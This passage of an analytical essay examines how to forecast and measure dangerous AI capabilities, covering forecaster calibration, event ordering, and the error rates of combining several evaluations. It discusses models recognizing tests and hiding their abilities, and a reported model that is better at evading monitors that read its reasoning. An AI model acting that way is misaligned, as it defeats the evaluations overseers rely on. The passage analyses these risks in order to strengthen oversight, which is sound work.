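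One year proves little, since a good forecaster can be unlucky. But suppose the forecasters answer 100 similar questions and B's probabilities are right. The government acts 22 times, which matches A's overall forecast of 22 percent, but checking A's forecasts separately reveals two large errors that cancel out. The score crosses its line 60 times, while A forecast 30, and the government acts after 30 percent of those crossings, while A forecast 50 percent. A developer that relied on A would be unprepared for half of the crossings.

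The questions also have to specify the order of events. If a government restricts a model in March and the developer cancels its release, the outside score may never cross the threshold, even if the danger was real. Forecasters can ask whether the score will cross the threshold by a certain date and whether the government will act in the six months after that, and record any earlier restriction separately.

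### When every measure has faults

A skeptic can object that none of these measures is fully independent. Developers decide who may test their models, and they hold most of the records of what the models do. They can also have financial ties to the evaluators. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture, with which it already runs a joint business group, to examine its practices from inside the company. Cotra argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. If that's right, even a tester with full access and no financial ties could miss the danger.

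The objection is correct, but it matters less if the measures have unrelated errors. OpenAI similarly argues for combining fixed tests, observations of models at work and deliberate attempts to provoke misbehavior, because each has different weaknesses. If three measures with unrelated errors each have a 30 percent chance of missing a serious danger, all three will miss it only 2.7 percent of the time.

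The benefit largely disappears if the measures share a weakness. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the model recognizes tests and hides its behavior well enough to defeat all three measures. Each measure could still miss the danger 30 percent of the time overall, but all three would now miss it together about 20 percent of the time. A fourth test with the same weakness would barely lower that rate.

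More triggers also mean more false alarms. If each of the three has a 10 percent chance of going off when nothing is wrong, at least one will do so 27 percent of the time. That may be acceptable for starting an assessment, which takes a few weeks of work. For a more drastic step, such as withdrawing a model, a developer could require two of the three to agree. This reduces false alarms to about 3 percent, but it misses a real danger 22 percent of the time even if the errors are unrelated.

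A model that hides its abilities when it recognizes a test could mislead the ECI, METR's task lengths and AISI's tests, so these three measures may not be independent. Searching a developer's transcripts adds a different kind of evidence, though perhaps not a fully separate one. According to thezvi, OpenAI found that in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra is better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Reports from people harmed by AI are uneven, and AI's involvement can be uncertain, but they don't require a developer's cooperation. The breach reports in Japan, for example, would keep arriving even if every AI company stopped admitting testers.
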